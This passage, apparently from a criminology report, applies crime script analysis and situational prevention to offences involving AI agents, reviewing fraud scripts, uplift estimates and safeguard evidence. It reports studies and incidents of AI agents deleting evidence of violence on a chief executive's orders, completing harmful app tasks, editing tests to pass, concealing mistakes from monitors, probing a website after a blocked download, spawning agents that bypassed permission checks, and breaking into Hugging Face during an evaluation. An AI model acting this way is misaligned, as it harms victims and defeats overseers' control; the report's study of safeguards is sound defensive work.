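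Some offences may not suit crime script analysis at all. In *Beyond the data set*, Henriksen and Keatley (2026) examine its use in investigating the abduction and murder of children. They warn that statistical analysis of criminal cases can look like scientific profiling even though many such cases follow no clear pattern. If accounts of an offence share no sequence, the analyst may have mixed up several tracks, or the offence may have no routine.

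Scripts also go out of date, and those involving AI agents probably do so faster than most. The analyst should date each entry and review the script when the firm gives its agent new powers, when a new model replaces the one tested, when a safeguard comes into use, or when a case doesn't fit the script. Such a case may be a fluke or the first sign of a new method.

### Ekblom and Gill's criticisms

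In 2016 Paul Ekblom and Martin Gill published a critique of the method's foundations. They admired Cornish's work but thought the idea it borrowed from cognitive science was too narrow and partly confused. Abelson wanted to explain how people get through familiar routines without thinking, whereas criminologists take routines apart to find the decisions that a safeguard could change. The original idea also blurs the difference between knowing about a routine, as someone who can follow the plot of a heist film does, and being able to carry it out.

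Ekblom and Gill distinguish competence, what somebody is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The distinction applies to tests of AI agents because a transcript records one performance, and an agent that failed or refused on that occasion might succeed with different tools or instructions.

They also distinguish descriptive scripts from explanatory ones. A descriptive script records what offenders repeatedly do, which may be enough for detectives linking crimes committed by the same person. An explanatory script adds what each step is for and what makes it work. For the invoice track, a descriptive script would record that the offender uses a real supplier's name, and an explanatory script would add that this works because the agent approves bills from known suppliers without asking anybody. A reader could then see that changing the agent's rule would make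 the name much less useful to the offender.

Explanations in a script also need evidence. Some of the students who scripted the robbery wrote down the robber's motives as though they had seen them, and one reported what the robber had said although the film had no sound. The script should likewise leave an agent's reasons blank unless there is good evidence for them.

Ekblom and Gill's third proposal is to script offenders' actions together with those of the people who might stop them. Offenders try to hide while others watch for them, and an offender who is challenged needs a plausible answer. Ekblom and Gill call these encounters "script clashes", and argue that prevention consists largely of arranging them so that the offender loses. The same person can hinder or help an offence. A security guard may prevent a theft, make it easier by falling asleep, or take a bribe to help. The firm's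 agent can also do both, since it obstructs an invoice that fails its checks and helps one that passes.

All this makes a script longer and harder to write, and Ekblom and Gill concede that many of their ideas may not be immediately useful to practitioners. For designing safeguards, the purpose of each step and the actions of the other side seem worth the extra work, but the evolutionary origins of the offender's behaviour, which they also discuss, probably aren't.

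### A script of email fraud

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a crime script that included a role for AI. The offence is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a superior and sends an urgent request for money to somebody who can authorise payments. If the victim pays, the fraudster quickly launders the money. The script's writer had seen an attempt on a small sports club. The message asked for a modest sum and gave a plausible reason, but its tone was slightly wrong, and the treasurer became suspicious.

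The first four of the script's seven steps are research, including finding a victim, choosing whom to impersonate and settling on a pretext. This used to take so long that fraudsters mostly targeted larger businesses. Talos argues that AI can automate all four steps, making small sums from many victims worth pursuing. AI can also tailor the message to the organisation at the fifth step. The sixth step is delivery, and the seventh depends on the victim.

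Talos proposes a way to interfere with each part:

- **Research (steps 1–4):** Defenders can invent decoy organisations for AI agents to find. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to them, so email services can block whoever does.
- **Writing (step 5):** AI providers can look for repeated patterns of research and message-writing, although a single malicious request is hard to tell from ordinary business.
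- **Delivery (step 6):** Email services can limit or block accounts that behave oddly or send a great deal of mail.
- **Payment (step 7):** Organisations can train their staff, insist on verified purchase orders and wait before paying.

The script shows that four different parties could act, and a reader with no technical background can follow it. Talos also ranks the options and judges delivery the most effective point to intervene. This may well be right, since every message has to pass through an email service, but the article gives no figures for how many frauds any of the measures stopped. The one success it describes came at the seventh step, when the treasurer noticed the tone, and better-tailored messages would make that clue less reliable.

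Checking the script against the procedure reveals two more gaps. The script ends with the victim, although the fraudster still has to receive and launder the money, which a bank might be able to freeze. The script is also general and covers more than one track. A company with a finance department can require purchase orders for everything, but a sports club with a volunteer treasurer probably won't, and might do better with a rule that two people approve each payment.

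### Scripts drafted by language models

Reading hundreds of case files is slow, so researchers have been looking for ways to automate some of the work. In *Supporting crime script analyses of scams with natural language processing*, Lwin Tun and Birks (2023) explored using automated text analysis to help produce crime scripts of scams. Language models have since made such work easier, but the available error rates are mostly for parts of the task, not all of it.

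Finding the relevant passage is one such part. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the description of the crime from Slovak court decisions. Its answers matched those of human annotators in about 90% of cases. An elaborate set of hand-written search patterns did about as well, while a simple set reached only 34.5%. Gemini Flash 2.0 is now old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

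Another part is labelling. *Advancing urban management* (2025) used a language model to extract key information from 3,507 news reports about crime, and found a reliability of 0.92 between the model's labels and human coders' labels. This measures agreement, so it doesn't translate directly into an error rate of 8%. News reports are also biased towards unusual crimes, which editors prefer.

The fraud-detection project *SCRIPTMIND* comes closer to scripting. When its model judges part of a Korean phone conversation to be a scam, it has to predict what the scammer will say next, identify the scammer's current and likely next aims, and point to the evidence. That amounts to drafting the next step of a script, though only for one type of offence and one conversation at a time. Borrion and colleagues reported in June 2026 that they were testing their eight principles as prompts for language models.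 Those tests should give a more direct answer.

Until then, small errors call for caution because they add up over a whole script. If a model got each of nine steps right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only 39% of the time. A language model may also fill a gap with a plausible step, much as the students did when they described what the robber had done before the film began. An analyst can guard against this by requiring the model to quote the passage behind each step and to leave a blank where there is none. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no quoted passage to check, so somebody still needs to read a sample of the files in full.

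## Estimating what an agent adds at each step

A finished script lists what an offence requires. An agent that can carry out one of the scenes may still add almost nothing, because the offender could easily do that part without it. The analyst therefore has to compare each scene with and without the agent on six factors: skill, time, cost, the number of attempts, exposure to detection, and the need for accomplices who might refuse.

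The table does this for one scene of the invoice track, in which the offender prepares a false invoice in the name of a real supplier. The entries are invented.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The offender has to know how the supplier writes | The offender has to describe what they want |
| Time | An hour for each invoice | A few minutes |
| Cost | Mostly the offender's own time | A few pence for the model |
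| Attempts | A handful of firms a week | Hundreds of firms a week |
| Exposure | Nobody else sees the draft | The agent's provider may keep a record |
| Accomplices | Perhaps a friend who writes better | Nobody |

In most of these rows, the agent helps the offender, but it also increases the offender's exposure unless it runs on an open-weight model. An analyst who looked only for ways the agent helps would miss that.

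Researchers call the difference between the two columns "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. The phrase "without the agent" is similarly unclear, because an offender who loses access to one agent still has a search engine, old invoices to copy and perhaps another AI model.

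*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline in which attackers get no significant benefit from any AI. That baseline is right for a government that wants to know how AI as a whole affects crime. A company deciding whether to restrict its own agent should compare it with whatever offenders would use instead, which will usually make the agent's contribution look smaller.

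### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the invoice fraud has five scenes, and each succeeds with the probability shown if the scenes before it have succeeded.

| Scene | Chance of success | Attempts completed if an agent made this scene certain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a firm and a supplier | 0.9 | 10.8% |
| Preparing a convincing invoice | 0.3 | 32.4% |
| Getting it into the accounts inbox | 0.8 | 12.2% |
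| Winning the firm's approval | 0.5 | 19.4% |
| Collecting the money | 0.9 | 10.8% |

Without an agent, the offender completes 9.7% of attempts (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). An agent that chose firms perfectly would raise the first probability to 1.0, but the completion rate only to 10.8%. An agent that raised the chance of preparing a convincing invoice from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the completion rate to 19.4%, though it might well look less alarming than the first agent in a demonstration because four in ten of its invoices would still be unconvincing.

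Suppose the developer trains the agent to refuse every request to prepare a false invoice. The completion rate falls back to 9.7%, because the offender prepares the invoice by hand. Refusal can remove only what the agent added, but a measure that acts on the offence itself can lower the rate further. If the firm telephones the supplier whenever bank details change, and this cuts the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.1, the offender completes 1.9% of attempts by hand and 3.9% with the agent's help.

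Refusal matters much more when the offender couldn't have prepared a convincing invoice without the agent. Such an offender completes 19.4% of attempts with the agent's help and none alone, so an agent that always refused would prevent all of those crimes. It makes sense to calculate this separately for beginners and experienced offenders, though the analyst then needs a rough estimate of how many there are of each.

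An agent might also make attempts cheaper without changing any of the five probabilities. If offenders then make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, completed offences rise from about 10 to 97. Even if the hurried attempts were only half as likely to succeed, there would be about 49. A mediocre agent that is cheap to run can therefore lead to more offences than a brilliant one that is expensive to run.

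More attempts also increase the offender's risk of arrest, however. If each attempt carried a 1% risk, the offender would be arrested on average at the hundredth attempt and would almost never reach 1,000. The larger figure therefore assumes a tiny risk per attempt. That may be true for an anonymous fraudster abroad, but it is much less plausible for somebody who has to turn up in person.

### What the multiplication leaves out

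The calculation treats an offence as a single path that the offender tries once. Repeat attempts can raise the completion rate more than the agent does. An offender who makes three independent tries at the invoice by hand will produce a convincing one 66% of the time and complete 21.3% of offences, slightly more than with one try using the agent.

It also leaves out branches. Murray and colleagues distinguish attacks in which several techniques must all work, attacks in which any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, and attacks in which the attacker must pick one. If two techniques work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance of success is 6% in the first case, 44% in the second and at most 30% in the third. Mistaking one case for another can cause a bigger error than any reasonable disagreement about the agent would.

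The probabilities change over time as both offenders and firms learn. Offenders find out which invoices get paid, while firms that have lost money start checking. The scenes can also affect one another, since an invoice good enough to pass as genuine probably makes approval more likely too. In that case, doubling one probability would more than double the number of completed crimes.

Murray and colleagues applied a fuller version of the calculation to nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the harm from each success, then compared the result with their baseline. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the nine.

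Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of the cases. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The exact figures in a table that a company fills in over an afternoon are no more reliable, so it is better to try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes. In the invoice example, preparing a convincing invoice remains the weakest point in the offender's plan if its chance of success is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

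### Accomplices who might refuse

People who need help with a crime have to ask somebody, who may refuse or go to the police. Experiments can partly show whether an agent removes this obstacle. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants watched a die roll in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number. In one study, they wrote instructions for either another person or a language model to report the rolls for them.

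The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports how often people and GPT-4 carried out fully dishonest instructions. In a dice game, people did so only 42% of the time, even though they could earn a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. In a tax-evasion game, the rates were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4. If a crime needed three helpers who each decided independently at the dice-game rates, an offender would get all three 7% of the time with people and 80% with GPT-4.

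Those percentages shouldn't be used unadjusted in a script for serious crime, because the participants were cheating for a few cents and GPT-4 is several generations old. Both people and current models would probably refuse more often if asked to help with a burglary. But the gap is large enough to justify giving "needs an accomplice" its own row in the comparison.

Delegation also changed what people asked for. 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15% asked for complete honesty when a machine did the reporting and they could set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. An agent might therefore lead people to offend who otherwise wouldn't, as well as help existing offenders. The evidence for this is weaker when people write their instructions in ordinary language, as they do with most agents. In that version of the dice game, Köbis and colleagues found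 no sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, April 2026) puts language models in the position of accomplices to a much worse crime. It adapts an Anthropic experiment on simulated blackmail. The agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with orders to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then sends a message saying they are injured, trapped in the basement and need help. The chief executive tells the agent that the problem has gone away permanently and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

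Rivasseau ran this ten times on each of 16 models and read all 160 responses. In 105 of them, or 66%, the agent deleted the evidence. In 85 of those, it first acknowledged the fraud, the violence or both in its written reasoning. Seven models deleted evidence every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. In most runs where the agent refused, it did nothing further, and only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

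This is good evidence that many models available in January 2026, when Rivasseau ran the tests, would go along with a serious crime under some instructions. It is weak evidence of how often, because the results depend on one scenario and its wording. The instructions told the agent in advance to delete suspicious messages to protect the firm from liability. In earlier drafts of the scenario, GPT-4.1 refused when the chief executive openly mentioned murder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied when the signs of injury were subtler.

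The refusals are also hard to interpret. When Rivasseau asked the four resistant models whether they were in a test, Claude Sonnet 4 said yes every time and GPT-5.2 said yes in seven of ten runs. These two models may have refused because they recognised a test, although the question itself was a strong hint that they were in one.

Deleting the messages is also a scene in the crime script that takes no skill. A chief executive could probably do it personally or order a technician to do it. The agent contributes by replacing a technician who might have called an ambulance.

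### Whether agents can finish the job

AgentHarm and SafeArena, two early benchmarks from 2025, gave agents short harmful tasks involving a few software tools or websites and counted how many they refused and how many they finished. Both are now mainly of historical interest, since later tests use longer tasks and stronger models.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, moved the test to real phones and commercial apps. They ran five agents on 50 harmful tasks, while a person approved each step and blocked final actions that would have hurt somebody. The agents completed 68.8% of the tasks on average, but results varied widely.

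| Agent | Refused | Completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 76% | 6% | 204 seconds |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20% | 78% | 272 seconds |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14% | 86% | 320 seconds |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 0% | 78% | 58 seconds |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 0% | 96% | 89 seconds |

Sun and colleagues also did the 50 tasks by hand, taking 78 seconds for each. Gemini-3.1-Pro took four times as long. A thousand such tasks would take a person almost 22 hours. The agent would take nearly four days and cost about $215, but the offender could do something else during that time or add more phones.

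Some of the results depend on what counts as harm. A task counted as harmful if its outcome would break one of six laws and regulations, which cover posts that flaunt wealth to provoke comparison. Few countries would treat such posts as a crime. For tasks that involved posting or reporting in bulk, an agent needed only two actions to succeed. The experiment therefore shows that agents can operate the apps, but only suggests that they could do so thousands of times without the apps' owners noticing.

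When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl-1.5-8B to judge whether instructions were harmful, it judged 68.8% of them correctly, but it refused none when given the same instructions as tasks. Asking a model whether a task is harmful therefore reveals little about whether it will do the task. The result also suggests that a separate check on requests, before the agent starts, could catch many harmful ones that the agent would not refuse.

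Physical crimes are harder to test safely, so *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates them in text. Eight models played the criminal in 40 crimes, including theft, kidnapping and prison breaks, with guards and police who could raise the alarm and make arrests. Success ranged from 14% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Doubao-1.6. Five human volunteers completed 19 of the 40 crimes, but this figure isn't directly comparable, because a crime counted as completed if any one of up to three players succeeded.

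The models' most sophisticated behaviour was deceiving people and coordinating a team, and they rarely did anything technically advanced. This result probably overstates their ability, because a language model also decided how the guards reacted, and a simulated guard may be easier to persuade than a real one. The result is more useful to an analyst as a list of scenes to investigate than as a source of probabilities.

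### Comparing offenders with and without AI

An agent's success at a task in a test doesn't show that offenders would gain from using it, because they may already manage the task without it. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a programme to identify the critical stages at which AI could make a crime more successful. The institute's researchers then test models, study anonymised usage data for signs of misuse, and ask specialists to play the part of criminals.

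The Institute's fraud study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, follows much the same logic as a crime script. It divides romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives into six stages each: planning, gathering information, falsification, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. The researchers wrote two questions for every stage and put them to 14 models, with the criminal purpose either stated or disguised as an innocent one.

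This produced 20,088 evaluations. An automated grader scored each answer from 1 to 6 on how ready it was to use, and 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a fraudster could use the material immediately. That share was 22.5% for models retrained to remove their safeguards. An innocent cover story raised the average score by 0.86 points, while the supposed criminal's skill made little difference.

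The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that text-based models offered limited practical help with fraud. That was a fair reading of those models, but they date from 2025 and only answered questions. An agent that can send the messages itself could save an offender a lot of work even if it provided no information beyond what a search engine would find. The study also had no group of people doing the same tasks with ordinary web search, so its comparison relies on experts' estimates of what such a search would find.

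A randomised trial supplies the missing group, and the Institute commissioned one on cyberattacks from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants a series of security challenges that formed three complete attack chains. Half of the participants had access to leading AI models. Nearly everybody failed the harder challenges, with or without AI.

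On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among participants with technical skills. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. Neither the differences in speed nor most of the differences in completing a whole chain were statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence at best. They fit the invoice example, in which the least skilled person had the most to gain.

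AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them enough basic skill, or enough motivation, to carry on. If that is right, multiplying probabilities scene by scene will understate the effect, because some people who would have given up at the start will now attempt the whole offence.

Refusals slowed people down but didn't necessarily stop them. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A script could record this as extra time, which matters more to someone making a thousand attempts than to someone making one.

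### Willingness, ability and added crime

These results measure different things, although news reports tend to treat them all as measures of how dangerous AI is. Willingness is how often an agent tries to do what a criminal asks. Ability is how often it succeeds when it tries. Added crime is the number of offences that would not have happened without the agent.

An agent can score low on completing criminal tasks because it refuses them or because it lacks the ability. GPT-5.4-medium completed only three of the 50 phone tasks, but it refused 38, leaving just 12 from which to judge its ability. Someone who got around the refusals might find the model very capable of helping with crime. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring refusal and ability separately. In their simulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at individual actions at similar rates (85% and 84%),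 but Haiku used more force or caused more damage than the crime required in 18% of runs, compared with 5% for Sonnet.

Neither willingness nor ability measures how much crime an agent adds. An agent that always agreed to choose a firm for the invoice fraudster, and always chose well, would score 100% on both but raise the share of completed frauds by 1.1 percentage points. An agent that refused nine requests in ten could still add a great deal of crime if offenders kept asking, or if it helped with the one scene where they used to fail.

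RAND's trial comes closer than the other tests to measuring what AI adds, because it had a comparison group. But its participants attacked practice systems the researchers had chosen. Real offenders also decide whether to commit a crime and whom to target, and victims, banks and neighbours may respond. Estimating added crime would require knowing how many offences of each kind took place, how many involved an agent, and what the offenders who used one would have done without it.

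Hardly anyone has figures on how much crime AI agents add. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported incidents of criminals using AI-generated content are rising, but there is little systematic data on how frequent or severe AI-enabled crimes are. Reports may be rising partly because police and journalists have started asking about AI. For most scenes, an analyst can therefore enter test results under willingness and ability, but only a reasoned guess under added crime.

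## Choosing safeguards and deciding who runs them

An analyst can choose sensible safeguards without knowing exactly how much crime an agent adds, because the script already records which scenes an offender can't skip, how many ways there are to carry out each one, and who could interrupt it. In the invoice fraud, the receiving firm's approval is a better place for a safeguard than the preparation of the invoice, even though an agent helps the fraudster most with preparation. Every version of the fraud needs that approval, and the firm controls it. The firm can't stop the fraudster from preparing the invoice by hand or with another model.

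The analyst should therefore start with the scenes where the offender has the fewest alternatives, and ask what would make each one harder, riskier or less profitable, and whether anything provokes or excuses it. For the approval scene, the firm could phone the supplier whenever bank details change, limit the bills its agent may approve alone, or hold the first payment to any new account for two days. The analyst then drops measures that nobody can run or that cost more than the fraud, and keeps a few that would fail for different reasons.

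In the earlier example, telephoning the supplier cut the completion rate for a fraudster using an agent from 19.4% to 3.9%. If the two-day hold let the firm stop half of the remaining payments, the rate would fall to 1.9%. That calculation assumes the two measures fail independently. If the clerk takes the supplier's number from the false invoice, the fraudster answers the phone and confirms the details, and the firm then has no reason to stop the payment during the hold.

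### The 25 techniques

*Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) provides the usual checklist for finding measures like these. It groups 25 techniques under the five aims of situational prevention. The examples in the table come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

| Aim | Techniques | Example |
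|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets, control access, screen exits, deflect offenders, control tools and weapons | Disabling stolen phones |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship, assist natural surveillance, reduce anonymity, use place managers, strengthen formal surveillance | Identity cards for taxi drivers |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets, remove targets, identify property, disrupt markets, deny benefits | Monitoring pawn shops |
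| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress, avoid disputes, reduce emotional arousal, neutralise peer pressure, discourage imitation | Fixed taxi fares |
| Remove excuses | Set rules, post instructions, alert conscience, assist compliance, control drugs and alcohol | Litter bins |

Target hardening is only one of the 25 techniques of situational prevention, although critics sometimes dismiss the whole approach as locks and bolts. Harsher punishment is not on the list. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* explains that this is because offenders can do a lot to avoid being caught but little to avoid punishment once caught.

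Hartel and Junger (2019), in *Computer science*, compared seven reviews that applied the techniques to computers and networks. The reviews often classified the same measure differently. Encrypting a laptop counts as hardening the target, because a thief has to break the encryption, and also as denying benefits, because the laptop is worth less to a thief who can't. This inconsistency hardly matters if the analyst uses the checklist to prompt ideas, but the gaps matter more. Hartel and Junger's table of popular security measures has only one entry for reducing provocations, prompt software patching. An analyst who borrows measures from computer security will probably leave that column almost empty too.

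### Whether situations create motives

The provocations column exists because of a criticism by Richard Wortley, a criminologist who has studied crime prevention in prisons. Wortley argued that reducing opportunities assumes someone already wants to offend, or is tempted to, but a situation can also create the motive. He called the features that do this precipitators and divided them into four kinds. Prompts give someone the idea, as when a shopper sees other people stealing. Pressures come from other people, such as a boss who tells an accountant to falsify the books. Permissions weaken a moral rule, for example by making it seem that everyone takes bribes. Provocations are stresses such as crowding, noise and equipment that keeps failing.

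In Wortley's account, precipitators first make a person ready to offend, and the person then weighs up the opportunity. This suggests that a safeguard can backfire, because an obtrusive barrier or a petty rule may itself provoke people.

Cornish and Clarke agreed that situations could have this effect but doubted that it explained much crime. They described three types of offender. The predator has decided to offend before arriving, usually somewhere else, and examines the situation only for effort, risk and reward. The mundane offender is an ordinary person who speeds or cheats on expenses and needs an excuse. The provoked offender would not have offended without pressure or provocation. Precipitators matter for mundane and provoked offenders, but a single exposure is usually too weak to turn anyone into an offender. That generally takes extreme provocation or a long period in a place the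 person can't leave, such as a prison, whereas someone already willing to steal needs only one opportunity.

Cornish and Clarke therefore fitted most of Wortley's techniques into the existing list of 16, which grew to 25, mainly by adding a column for provocations. They admitted that nobody could yet estimate how many offenders a situation had pushed into crime. Much of the disagreement comes from the different cases each side had in mind. Wortley's argument works best for prisons, and Cornish and Clarke's works best for burglary and car theft.

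Whether making an AI agent's task less frustrating helps prevent an offence depends on how the agent became part of it. A user who sets out to steal is much like the predator, and a less frustrating task for the agent won't change the user's mind. It may help when an agent oversteps while pursuing a lawful goal. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that precipitators fit the incidents of 2026 more closely than the 25 techniques do.

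Their main example is from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised noticeboard. One hesitating agent went ahead after another posted that authorisation had arrived, which Lemieux and Abouzeid class as a pressure. In Anthropic's security tests, the instructions wrongly stated that agents had no internet access, and one agent, in its written reasoning, treated this as permission to carry on. Tasks with no permitted solution counted as provocations. The comparison concerns only what came before the behaviour, so it doesn't require an agent to feel stress.

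The finding has limits. It rests on judgements of fit for 18 incidents, and Lemieux and Abouzeid left out cases in which a person directed the misuse, where opportunity should matter most. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some agents overstepped even with correct instructions, so faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation.

### Twelve measures for agents

The table translates the five aims into measures for agents. An analyst would normally choose three or four of them for a given script.

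| Aim | Measure | Scene it acts on | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Narrow permissions | Any scene that needs data, money or a device | The agent can't reach what its job doesn't require | Permissions grow over time, or a second agent lacks the limits |
| Effort | Identity checks | Opening an account | One person can't easily pose as many | Stolen identities pass, while some honest people have no papers |
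| Effort | Confirmation by the affected person | Opening or changing something of theirs | The owner can say no | The owner approves out of habit or under pressure |
| Effort | Refusal | Any request to the agent | The agent won't carry out the step | The user hides the purpose or turns to another model |
| Risk | Account-level monitoring | Preparation spread over many requests | The provider can see a pattern across requests | Other companies hold the rest of the pattern |
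| Risk | Logs | The aftermath | Investigators can trace who ordered what | Nobody reads them until the harm is done |
| Risk | Screening of job listings | Hiring a tasker | The platform holds doubtful jobs for review | The listing looks innocent by itself |
| Reward | Spending limits | Buying goods or help | A misused agent can spend only so much | The offence costs very little |
| Reward | Contact limits | Repeated messages to one person | A harasser can't send hundreds | One message may be enough to frighten somebody |
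| Reward | Delays | Just before an action that nobody can undo | Somebody has time to object | Nobody knows there is anything to object to |
| Provocations | A permitted way to stop | A task the agent can't finish properly | Reporting failure counts as an acceptable result | The operator still rewards only finished work |
| Excuses | A clear statement of scope | The start of a task | The agent has less ambiguity to resolve | A malicious user writes a different statement |

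Narrow permissions are the best starting point, because they don't depend on detecting anyone's purpose. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned AI model to an employee who misuses access their organisation gave them. It adds that a model could covertly extend its own access, so the operator needs to check what an agent can actually reach. At Anthropic, an employee's agent started more agents under old instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one of those agents deleted other jobs, probably by accident.

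When an operator blocks a route, it makes sense to tell the agent that reporting the obstacle is an acceptable way to finish, a step that is easy to overlook. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent that tried to download a public dataset from an Australian government health agency. A security service blocked the download, and within minutes the agent was probing the website for a weakness. It then got the same file from another of the agency's servers. This looks like the kind of backfiring barrier Wortley warned about, although one sequence of events can't prove that the block provoked the probing.

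### Handlers, guardians and place managers

Someone also has to run each measure. Lemieux and Abouzeid adapt the three roles from opportunity theory. The developer is a handler because it trains the agent and can monitor it. The operator, the person or company that deploys the agent and sets its instructions and permissions, is also a handler. Platforms are place managers. The organisation or person under attack is a guardian of its own systems or property. One company can have several roles. For example, a developer that runs tests is also the place manager for the environment where it runs them.

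All three roles failed in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI, as handler, had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. As place manager, OpenAI also ran an internal software store that agents could use to reach the internet. Hugging Face, as guardian, had security software that detected the attack but failed to alert the staff on duty.

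In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the guardians did better. An agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public ran it in an isolated environment.

The agent has no duty to prevent anything in this scheme, because it doesn't control its own training, permissions or surroundings. The developer is therefore responsible for training it to refuse or to stop safely. A victim doesn't acquire a duty just because they could have blocked the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid would make any such duty depend on the victim's resources, whether the burden is proportionate, and whether the victim already has a legal or contractual obligation.

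I would add a practical rule: give each measure to the party that can see the relevant fact early enough to act on it.

### Evidence for single measures

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested two of the measures separately. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass them all. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts, by editing the tests or by writing code to satisfy the faulty one.

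In half of the attempts, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change to a file. This warning is roughly equivalent to a sign about security cameras, and its effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. This didn't require anyone to watch the agents, and none of them cheated in 280 attempts. The two Claude models, which hadn't cheated before, made 80 of those attempts, but five models that had cheated made the other 200.

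The one sentence had a striking effect, but this part of the study was exploratory, and the sentence may have worked simply by settling which of two conflicting orders to follow. We can infer little from it about an agent whose user wants the crime and writes the instructions. The study also gives a reason to test safeguards on agents' behaviour. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked it about hypothetical dilemmas, yet it had the 86% cheating rate.

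Developers have also reported improvements in their own tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a hundredfold reduction when agents ran in the set-up used for products, and a significant fall in attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 when it encountered signs that an attack was unauthorised. They warn that each result comes from several measures combined in one context, so none shows that a particular technique works. If a developer adds monitoring, tighter permissions and new instructions together, any one of them might explain the improvement. The developer could find out which by repeating the test with a different measure removed each time.

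The next table assigns each of the twelve measures to a party and gives the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Who runs it | Role | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Operator | Handler | No isolated test |
| Identity checks | Platform | Place manager | Mixed: in one incident, a phone requirement obstructed an agent, but it then registered with an email provider that a software registry hadn't blocked |
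| Confirmation by the affected person | The person, through a system the platform builds | Guardian | One incident, in which a maintainer refused malicious code |
| Refusal | Developer | Handler | It slowed people in RAND's trial, but didn't necessarily stop them |
| Account-level monitoring | Developer or other provider | Handler | Weak: an OpenAI monitor that read 20% of training samples took six weeks to catch agents concealing mistakes |
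| Logs | Operator and provider | Handler | A warning about review had no reliable effect on cheating |
| Screening of job listings | Hiring platform | Place manager | Weak: Mehta and Deshkumar tested their rules only on the listings they had used to write them |
| Spending limits | Operator or card company | Handler or place manager | No direct test |
| Contact limits | Messaging platform | Place manager | No direct test |
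| Delays | Bank or platform | Place manager | No direct test |
| A permitted way to stop | Developer and operator | Handler | No isolated test |
| A clear statement of scope | Operator | Handler | Strong for cheating in programming tasks, unknown for crime |

Nobody appears to have measured how much spending limits, contact limits or delays reduce crime by AI agents. I would still use them, because they're cheap and they limit the damage even when detection fails. Logs are worth keeping too. Hartel and Junger point out that investigators need them after a crime and that knowing about them may deter people, although a log doesn't prevent a crime in itself.

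### Scripts for the people who step in

Someone who notices a crime may do nothing about it. Leclerc and Reynald's *When scripts and guardianship unite* describes Reynald's earlier interviews with 217 residents about crimes they had seen near their homes. Most preferred to call the police, 16% were willing to intervene directly, and 20% would do nothing. People were more willing to act when they felt safe, capable and responsible.

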